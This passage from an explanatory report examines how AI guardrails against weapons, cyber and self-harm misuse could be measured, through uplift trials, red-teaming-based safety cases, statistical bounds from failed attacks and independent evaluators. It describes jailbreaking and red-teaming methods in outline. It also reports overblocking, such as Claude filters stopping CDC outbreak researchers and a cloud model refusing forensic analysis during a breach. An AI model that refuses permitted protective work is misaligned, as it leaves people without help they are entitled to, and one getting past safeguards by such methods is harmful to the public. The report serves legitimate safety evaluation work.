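There are even fewer public figures on weapons. Constantin, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, writes that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model in summer 2025. Experts who read some of the conversations found the answers dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts. A few hundred people is less than one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. It is reassuring that so few people ask, but the relevant measure of the guardrails is the share of those people who got the help they asked for, which isn't public.

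### What overblocking costs

False refusals are easier to notice, because the people affected complain, but measuring them raises the same difficulty. The best published rates come from Anthropic's classifiers. The 2025 version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and in January 2026 Anthropic reported that its successor refused only 0.05% of production traffic. That figure includes any justified refusals. For example, if five of every million messages came from someone planning harm and the filter caught all five, 495 of the 500 messages it blocked would still be harmless.

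An average over all traffic also hides how unevenly blocks affect users, since most people never ask about pathogens. Suppose 1% of messages concern biology and all the blocks fall on them. An overall block rate of 0.05% would then mean that 5% of biology messages are blocked, and the rate would be higher still for people who study dangerous viruses. To calculate the rate for their own field, customers would need the company to publish both blocks and traffic by subject.

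Guardrails may most affect people whose work protects the public. Constantin reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during an outbreak of hantavirus, which spreads mainly from rodents and can be fatal. Constantin doesn't report how many requests Claude blocked, whether the researchers had another tool, or whether the blocks slowed the response. The article is good evidence that filters can block public health researchers during an outbreak, but it provides no basis for estimating how often this happens or how many people were harmed as a result.

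In July 2026, during a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the firm's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data from the attack, which delayed the response (Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*). Talos calls such delays a "safety penalty" and points out that attackers who use unrestricted models don't face them. Evidence of an attack contains malicious code and commands, so a filter that looks for these tends to block investigators too.

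Vetted access could prevent such blocks without loosening the filters for everyone, provided that the right people are enrolled before an emergency. A hospital or small company that doesn't expect to need it will probably discover the restriction during one.

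## Trials of whether the output helps anyone do harm

Records of misuse show what people asked a chatbot, but rarely what they could have done without it. For weapons and cyberattacks, a breached guardrail matters only to the extent that the answers let someone do more than they otherwise could. Researchers measure this difference, called uplift, in controlled trials.

In a typical trial, researchers divide volunteers at random into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use a language model and the web, and the other only the web. Random assignment should make the groups about equally able, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. Graders don't know which group produced each piece of work. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set a harmless task that needs similar skills, or ask for a written plan that nobody will carry out.

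GAO's covert test had no web-only group for comparison. Anthropic says the web is the baseline because it is the most easily accessible alternative.

Like OpenAI's 65% reduction in unsatisfactory answers, a ratio of success rates means little without the starting rate. A model that raises the success rate from 1% to 3% triples it, but only two more people in a hundred succeed.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

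*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a physical laboratory whether LLMs help novices do biology work. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

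In the trial, 77 people could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the web. The other 76 had only the web, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial doesn't test those filters. The models still had their refusal training, but growing cells and copying DNA are routine work that is unlikely to trigger a refusal. The trial therefore shows roughly what the models could add to web access for someone the filters didn't stop.

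The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the web group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the web group reached the step. Pooling the results of all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

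The trial doesn't rule out uplift from the models, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from the web group's 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. If the models had tripled the odds, it would have detected the effect about three times in four.

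The estimate of 1.4 does not prove uplift either. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and values below 1, which would mean the models hindered the novices. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after they had the results. Still, the analysis makes an average effect much above 2.6 unlikely for similar novices using models from mid-2025.

That was less than most specialists had expected. In a survey, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the web group and 27% of the model group would finish. One of the trial's researchers writes, in reflections published by METR (2026), that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. Even a large uplift in the laboratory might raise the overall danger by a smaller factor. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*,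 forecasters estimated that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double.

Part of the explanation is that the models made mistakes that novices couldn't catch, often proposing wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model, so more practised users might have got more out of the same models.

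Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build. But they could work only four hours a day and weren't allowed to study at home, limits a real attacker wouldn't face.

### Trials on a screen

Early trials of written plans, which used models now several generations old, also found that the models helped little. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a 100-person OpenAI trial in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet, and an exercise by the research organisation RAND in which models made no significant difference to how viable attack plans were.

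With newer models, uplift on computer-based tasks can be large. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. On three of the four task sets with expert scores for comparison, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

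Assignment was only partly random, because ten of the 57 participants alternated between working with and without models, but that alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large. However, the models often did better by themselves than the novices did with them.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that guardrails did almost nothing to hinder the participants, because 89.6% of those with models did not indicate any difficulty overcoming them. Their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. A participant who met a refusal may not have mentioned it, and exam-style biology questions don't state a harmful purpose the way a request for a weapon does.

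Answering questions is also different from planning an attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical attacks. Some used a search engine, some used an unreleased model, and some used a search engine on the first day and the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers counted uplift, the improvement from using the model, as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one.

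| Domain | Model's instructions rated expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological results show why a dangerous-looking answer is weak evidence of uplift. The model gave expert-level instruction about equally often in both domains, but it materially improved the plans in only one. The test was strict, so a "no" in the table doesn't rule out a smaller benefit. In chemistry, the model did improve some practical parts of existing plans.

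Amazon then trained the model further against the radiological uses and updated its filters. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the threshold. An uplift trial can therefore test a guardrail as well as a model. In this trial, though, Amazon was judging its own product, and the participants weren't trying to jailbreak it.

What a trial measures can depend on its baseline. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The plans made with Beam scored lower. This suggests that releasing Beam adds little for someone who already has Kimi K3, but both could still be far more useful than a web search. If each developer compares its model only with the most helpful one already available,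 every release can look harmless while the help available to attackers keeps growing.

In cybersecurity, *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested defenders rather than attackers. Among 58 participants, those who worked with a language model raised fewer false alarms about phishing emails and missed fewer intrusions. This shows that a model can improve security work, but recognising an attack is a different skill from carrying one out. Trials of attackers could be more realistic than those in biology, because volunteers can break into a practice network without hurting anyone. A cyberattack also takes place largely on a computer, so improvement in a computer-based trial is closer to improvement in practice than it is in biology, where someone still has to grow a virus.

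### What developers conclude about their own models

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI developers and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Other developers, including Amazon and Reflection, have published trials since then, but Anthropic's are among the most detailed.

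In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs but no weapons background wrote a laboratory protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Protocols written with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with the older Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview protocols were also significantly better than those from a group that had only the web, though that group had just six members. None of the protocols would have worked, since even the best had two critical failures.

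Anthropic ran its trials on versions of the models with the refusal training removed. The results show what an attacker could gain if the guardrails failed completely, without any loss of output quality that a jailbreak might cause.

The results for Mythos 5 in June were harder to interpret. In Anthropic's chemistry trial, people with the model did significantly better than those with only the internet, but the two groups had only seven and three people. In another exercise, six two-person teams designed a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists beat all three teams that included specialists, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Graders estimated that the work would have taken about 72 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. No team worked without the model, so the 72-day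 estimate is untested, and six teams are too few to rule out luck.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, though it says this is hard to establish with full confidence. It concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also said Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success".

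Those two statements are consistent only because of how Anthropic defines the threshold. In April, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" capable groups make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic admitted then that a very literal reading of those words already covered many models, and said it would probably revise them. By June, a model crossed the threshold only if it could replace the rare specialists such a project would need. A model that cannot replace them might still make a team much more likely to succeed. The finding of material help is therefore a better guide to how much the risk has grown than the verdict on the threshold.

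Anthropic launched Fable 5 with broad biology filters regardless of that verdict. It also warned that a determined state could have a significant chance of getting the unguarded capabilities, for instance by stealing the model's weights.

### When the information is already public

Companies often respond to reports of harmful output by pointing out that the information was already public, as OpenAI did after the Las Vegas explosion. The argument is that a chatbot adds nothing by repeating facts that people could find in a library or through a search engine.

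Gupta and colleagues argue that the danger is that a model may reduce the time, skill and judgement a person needs to turn scattered information into a coherent plan. A trial can test this directly by comparing people who have a model and the web with people who have only the web. Both groups can find the same public facts, so if the group with the model does better, it must have gained something other than secret information.

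Some of that help comes from combining information quickly. Experts who tested Mythos Preview said it could compress weeks of reading across several disciplines into one session. Several found it most helpful in the areas they knew least about, although one warned that people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field.

Models' help with troubleshooting may matter more than their explanations. Zhang and colleagues found that access to models increased by 37 percentage points the share of responses in which a major error was corrected, but didn't significantly change how often people did their own research. However, only 12% of participants named error detection as the most useful kind of help. AI software identified the corrections, so the 37-point figure deserves some caution.

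A model can also encourage someone to start and keep going. In Hong and colleagues' trial, more people in the model group started the tasks, and Zhang and colleagues found that models made people more confident. That confidence can be misplaced, since people who said they were 100% sure of an answer were right only about 45% of the time with models and 35% without. Anthropic's graders also saw the model elaborate on unworkable ideas without challenging them, which could waste months of an attacker's time.

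Other results support the companies' argument. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. The group without models scored 58% and the group with them 53%, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers suspect that the models usually helped partly by finding the right literature. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this task, so the result isn't conclusive.

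Even when the information a model gives was already public, a trial is therefore still needed to find out whether the output helps anyone do harm. A guardrail that blocked only secret facts would miss most of the help these trials found, while one that blocked synthesis and troubleshooting would stop much of what ordinary scientists use a model for.

### The same guardrail on a more capable model

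A guardrail can become inadequate without getting any weaker. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to get help with a weapon and the guardrails stop 99% of them, so ten get through. With web search alone, each has a 1% chance of succeeding. If the model raises that to 1.1%, it adds 0.01 expected successes a year. If the next model raises it to 5%, it adds 0.4, or 40 times as many, behind exactly the same guardrail. To bring the figure back down to 0.01, the developer would have to let through only one person in 4,000 instead of one in 100. (These numbers are invented, but a safety case would need real estimates of the same quantities.)

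Models have become much more capable since Hong and colleagues' trial. On a test of practical virology, Zhang and colleagues' novices scored 5% with the web alone and 28% with models from 2025, while experts scored 22%. Mythos 5 scored 56% by itself. High scores don't guarantee that a model will help novices in the laboratory, since the models in Hong and colleagues' trial already did well on such tests. But better models may make fewer of the errors that hindered the novices in that trial.

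Robots may also do some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model wrote and ran a procedure that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. Few novices own such a robot, but those with access to one would need less manual skill.

Trials can be too slow to keep up with these changes. Hong and colleagues' study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. A METR author proposes a large trial about every six months, with faster benchmarks in between. This suits hosted models, because a company can still tighten their guardrails after a trial, but it doesn't suit open-weight models. The author also wants trials of expert teams, though these teams are harder to recruit and their success is harder to measure.

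A METR author argues that companies should have good filters ready before any trial shows they are needed, because the filters take months to build. Using them early also gives a company time to reduce false refusals. But filters block some legitimate requests, so the case for using them early is stronger when the possible harm is a pandemic than when it is a phishing email.

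## How a systematic test of adequacy would work

Expert attackers can measure how much work it takes to get past a guardrail, and uplift trials can measure how much the model's answers help people do harm. To judge whether the guardrails are adequate, evaluators have to combine both measurements with an estimate of how many people will try, and compare the result with a limit they chose beforehand.

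Developers can set out that reasoning in a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a British defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for a chatbot whose developer bans suspicious accounts therefore doesn't cover the same model in an app without bans. If a model can't give dangerous help, its developer can base the safety case on capability tests instead of guardrails, but once the model can give such help, the case depends on guardrails.

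### Five steps from the UK AI Security Institute

UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in 2025, divides the work into five steps:

1. The developer states what its guardrails must prevent, which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
2. It lists the guardrails it plans to use. Some stop the system from giving harmful answers, some keep attackers from using the system at all, and some keep the other guardrails working over time.
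3. It gathers evidence that they work, from expert attacks, fixed benchmarks and automated attacks. Outsiders either collect this evidence or check the developer's own.
4. It plans how often to test again, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and writes down why. The Institute would like outsiders to review that document, and the public to see at least a redacted version.

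Most companies' usage policies forbid using a model for cyberattacks. That rule applies to users. The Institute asks the developer to turn it into a requirement that the guardrails prevent such use, and testers can then check whether they do.

Experts should attack the guardrails both separately and together. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) explains that separate tests show which component is weak, while testing the whole system can reveal problems that arise only when sound components interact.

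These steps don't determine how much risk is acceptable. A developer could follow all five and still set itself an easy requirement, but outsiders could at least see the requirement and object to it.

### Turning effort into risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could add the missing numbers, using a hypothetical developer as the example. The team included members of the Institute.

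The developer worries about novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Someone counts as making an attempt only after spending more than two weeks on it. The developer sets a limit on the expected harm its product may add, measured, for instance, in deaths per year.

To measure the effort needed to get past the guardrails, experts write a set of requests that represents what such an attacker would need to know. Red-teamers then try to get answers, wording and ordering the requests however they like and using anything a novice could buy, including black-market jailbreaks. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without guardrails. Plotting requests answered against hours spent gives a curve for each red-teamer.

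Constant bans would interrupt the red-teamers' search, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. During the main test, the system tells red-teamers when it would have banned them but lets them continue. A different team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer adds that time to the red-teamers' total for each ban. Suppose a red-teamer gets 50 answers in 20 hours and would have lost six accounts on the way. If each new account takes ten hours to set up, the answers would have taken 80 hours with bans enforced.

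Every 24 hours, the hypothetical developer also retrains its model and its filters on newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests before the next update, while a real attacker could use only a few answers a day. In the test, the developer therefore also updates them after every three successful requests.

**The risk that remains.** Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected yearly harm as

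*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* the average damage if one succeeds. The chance of success after spending time *t* is *p*(*t*), and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates the uplift as the difference between *R* with its guarded product on the market and *R* with no such product.

Guardrails enter the calculation as a delay. Let *p*₁ be the chance of success with an unguarded model and *p*₂ the chance with a guarded one. If an attacker makes *Q* useful requests a day, and getting *r* requests past the guardrails takes *E*(*r*) extra days, then

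*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

In words, attackers who get past the guardrails can achieve as much as before, but they get there later, and some give up first.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten people a year make an attempt, and that eight give up after two months and two after six. Suppose also that the guardrails triple the time everything takes, so six months of work gets an attacker only as far as two months would without them.

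| Situation | Chance of success after two months | Chance of success after six months | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.1% | 1% | 0.028 |
| Model without guardrails | 2% | 6% | 0.28 |
| Model with guardrails | 0.2% | 2% | 0.056 |

Without guardrails, the model adds about 0.25 successes a year, or one every four years. With them, it adds 0.028, or one every 36 years, so the guardrails remove almost 90% of the added risk. But if the developer had promised that the product would add no more than one success a century, it would still fail the test. The developer would have to strengthen the guardrails or restrict who can use the model.

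After release, the red-teamers keep working, because many more people are looking for jailbreaks and sharing them. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to fix the guardrails or restrict access. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because each attempt at misuse takes so long. They assumed that the jailbroken model would be as useful as one without guardrails, in line with Zhu and colleagues' advice not to count on jailbreaks making a model worse.

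### Objections to the calculation

Nobody knows how many people will try to cause a catastrophe or how long they will persist, so experts have to guess. In the example above, the product fails if ten people a year make an attempt but passes if only three do, because it then adds 0.0084 successes a year. The result therefore depends on the number of people who try, which no test of the guardrails can measure.

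Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally better than having no model. This is reasonable because a developer that releases a product without doing the calculation is also guessing, and writing the guess down lets critics see which input decides the result. Developers can also choose pessimistic values for all the inputs, but values that are too pessimistic will cause false alarms and hold back products that are safe enough.

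A more practical objection is that the developer judges itself. It selects the experts, hires the red-teamers and decides when they have searched for long enough. Clymer and colleagues propose that it choose red-teamers for their skill, pay them large sums for getting past the safeguards, and make sure they own no shares in the company. That should make the attacks more serious, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing convenient estimates elsewhere. Expert assessment is the only evidence listed for several claims in the example, including the claim that the requests are representative.

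The attackers may also differ from those the developer imagined. Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers are novices acting independently. Boko Haram's AI units had trainers, outside helpers and spare accounts, and could pass on whatever worked. A developer could run the same calculation for organised groups, but it would need red-team groups with similar support, and even less is known about how many such groups exist.

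Finally, the method suits only some harms. Clymer and colleagues say the case is hard to make where a few requests can do serious damage, or where the damage comes too quickly for the developer to react. That rules out most fraud. The method also suits self-harm poorly, because the person at risk isn't an attacker whom a delay might discourage.

Measures other than guardrails can also lower the total. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks as an alternative. In the formula, that lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, even if the chatbot is no harder to jailbreak.

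### What 300 failed attacks can show

Suppose testers attack a product 300 times and never succeed. As with FAR.AI's fruitless searches, the most we can do is put an upper limit on the true success rate. It is the rate *p* at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%

This is the 95% upper bound. A convenient shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.

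The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If 30 testers make ten attempts each, they aren't, because each tester tends to reuse the same ideas. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if one attempt tells us nothing about the tester's others and 1 if all ten always have the same result. With *m* attempts per tester and a correlation of ρ, the 300 attempts are worth roughly

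300 / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, that is 300 / 5.5, or about 55, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%.

Suppose, for illustration, that a product faces 100,000 malicious attempts a year. A bound of 1% allows up to 1,000 successes, and a bound of 5.5% allows up to 5,500. Both results are also compatible with no successes. To show with the same confidence that there would be no more than ten successes a year, the testers would need 30,000 independent attempts without a success.

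Adding testers lowers the bound far more than adding attempts by the same testers. If the 30 people made 20 attempts each, the effective sample would grow only from 55 to 57. If 60 people made five attempts each, the total would still be 300, but the effective sample would be 100 and the bound 3%. To estimate the share of attackers who eventually get through, rather than the share of attempts that succeed, we have to count each tester once, so 30 testers who all fail give a bound of about 10%.

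The testers can't estimate the correlation from 300 failed attacks, so they have to take it from earlier tests in which some attacks worked. The bound also holds only for attackers like the testers. It would be too high for a typical novice if the testers were experts, and too low for everyone once somebody published a working jailbreak.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

Hardly anyone can pay for 30,000 independent expert attacks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict rare failures from a much smaller test. The method relies on the variation in a model's replies to the same prompt. A prompt that the model refuses a hundred times may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer, and that chance helps predict failures even if no harmful answer appears in the test.

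The researchers estimated this chance for each prompt in the test, then looked at the ten prompts with the highest chances. They found that the highest chance grows predictably with the number of prompts, so they could extend the trend to larger numbers. If *p* is the highest chance among *n* prompts, each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *p* by about the same factor.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. These chances are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. Someone who finds that last prompt and repeats it 100 times will probably get the harmful answer, even though the original test of 1,000 prompts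 produced none.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models from 2024, with automatically written prompts that asked for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the correct value. That is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 2% could mean 0.2% or 20%. Across their main tests, their method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

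Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete replies and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would work more often than not.

The method assumes that the prompts people send after release are like the ones in the test, only more numerous. That may be true of ordinary traffic, or of many people copying jailbreaks from the same websites, but it isn't true of an attacker who studies each refusal and changes approach. Jones and colleagues didn't test such attackers. They suggest running the forecast continuously on real use, which would give a developer some warning before the first failure. The forecast could therefore supply part of the monitoring that a safety case needs,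 but it can't replace the red-teamers.

### A study that could settle the argument

GAO attacked live products without a control group, and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had a control group but no filters. A study that could persuade both critics and companies would need live products, a control group, and several things that neither study had.

To make the sample fair, critics and companies would first agree on lists of harms, languages and types of attacker, and the organisers would draw from them at random. Otherwise each side could accuse the other of picking cases that suited it. The languages should include some in which models have had little safety training, and the attackers should include novices, skilled jailbreakers and small teams.

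To test the product as people use it, testers would open ordinary accounts without telling the company which ones. All the company's filters and bans would stay on. Each tester would get the same budget, say 40 hours, $500 and five accounts, and could change tactics after every refusal or copy a jailbreak from a forum. The organisers would have to arrange legal protection for testers, since a company that takes its monitoring seriously may report them to the police.

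In tests involving weapons, the organisers would have to keep both the requests and the answers secret. Harmless substitute questions would be safer, but Clymer and colleagues point out that testers may be able to find the answers online, and a filter for dangerous biology may not block them.

To compare the chatbot with web search, half the testers, chosen at random, would do the same task with only a search engine. When the British institute was called the AI Safety Institute, its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* described plans for uplift tests that would compare what people can do with an AI system to what they can do with existing tools such as internet search. Specialists would score all the work without knowing who had used the chatbot.

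The group size needed depends on how often people succeed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%, the study needs about 200 people in each group. For a rise from 1% to 2%, it needs about 2,300. The specialists should therefore score the quality of unfinished work as well as count complete successes.

**Legitimate users.** Biologists, security staff and novelists would use the same product for their normal work during the same weeks, and the organisers would count how many requests were blocked in each field.

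Self-harm needs a separate part of the study because these conversations don't involve an attacker. Trained actors could play vulnerable users over several weeks, and clinicians could score whether the chatbot detected the danger and how well it responded.

Bengio and colleagues say good data on guardrails is lacking partly because companies develop and release models so quickly that realistic tests are difficult. A result may not hold a few months later, so the organisers should repeat a smaller version of the test after every major update. They should also keep some attacks secret so that companies can't train their models for the test. FAR.AI already withheld some attacks when it compiled *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

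Both sides should agree before the study begins on which results would support each side. The table gives suggested thresholds for a study of novices seeking help with a mass-casualty weapon, with 300 testers in each group.

| Measurement | Counts for "grossly insufficient" | Counts for "adequate" |
|---|---|---|
| Testers who get usable forbidden help | 45 or more of 300 (true rate probably above 11%) | None of 300 (true rate probably below 1%) |
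| Quality of plans, compared with web search alone | Clearly better, by at least a tenth of the scale | Precise enough to rule out an improvement that large |
| Legitimate requests blocked in the same field | Over 10%, while attackers still get through | Under 1% |
| Response to a reported jailbreak | Small variations still work a month later | The company has blocked it and its close variations within a month |

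Many results would fall between the columns and prove neither side right. The first two measurements might also support different conclusions. If 60 testers got forbidden answers but their plans were no better than those from web search, the guardrails would be easy to bypass, but bypassing them would add little. Critics and companies would then agree on the facts but still disagree about which standard of adequacy to use.

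Paying 600 testers $50 an hour for 40 hours each would cost $1.2 million per product, and specialists and secure facilities would add to that. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million, so the expense is not out of proportion for such research.

### Who could run it

The UK AI Security Institute tests guardrails before and after products are released, and its experts know how to adapt an attack. However, it did not name the two leading systems it compared in 2025. GAO has shown that a public body can attack live products without the companies' knowledge, but it didn't say which result belonged to which company. A government institute would have to name the system behind each result before customers or regulators could act on it.

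**Embedded evaluators** are outside experts who work inside an AI company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to bring them in, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

Anthropic has since allowed more outside scrutiny. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, as of 15 October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and much the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. METR can't see customer data, which would limit what it could learn about how often guardrails fail in real use.

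Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. This review is closer to the question of misuse, but Reuters says evaluators with SecureBio's level of access need Anthropic's approval to publish. A study with criteria for adequacy set in advance would be of little use if the company could block publication.

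Anthropic has also chosen the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already have a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but these business ties would give critics of Anthropic an easy reason to dismiss a favourable result.

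OpenAI said in October that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Evaluators depend on staff who are willing to talk to them, and one of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders.

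**Auditors required by law.** Embedded evaluation is voluntary, so a company can end it. In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), is the first US state law to require yearly independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. The audits start in 2028 and apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

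The auditors will check whether a company follows its own published safety framework. That framework must explain how the company uses outsiders to evaluate its protections against catastrophic risks, so it could commit the company to a study like the one above. But the framework could also require much less, and an auditor could then find that a company with weak guardrails complies fully. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says state officials will get the full audit reports and the public will get redacted summaries.

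TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, replied that both small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work (CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*). His reply doesn't address what auditors should measure, and neither does California's AB 1405, which, as introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency. The Institute's five steps, with agreed thresholds, could fill that gap before 2028.

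A public body could hire testers, open accounts and compare the results with web search without waiting for the audits or getting any company's permission. But to estimate the number of failures a year from the testers' success rate, it would need to know how many people attack each product, and the best evidence of that is in the companies' records.
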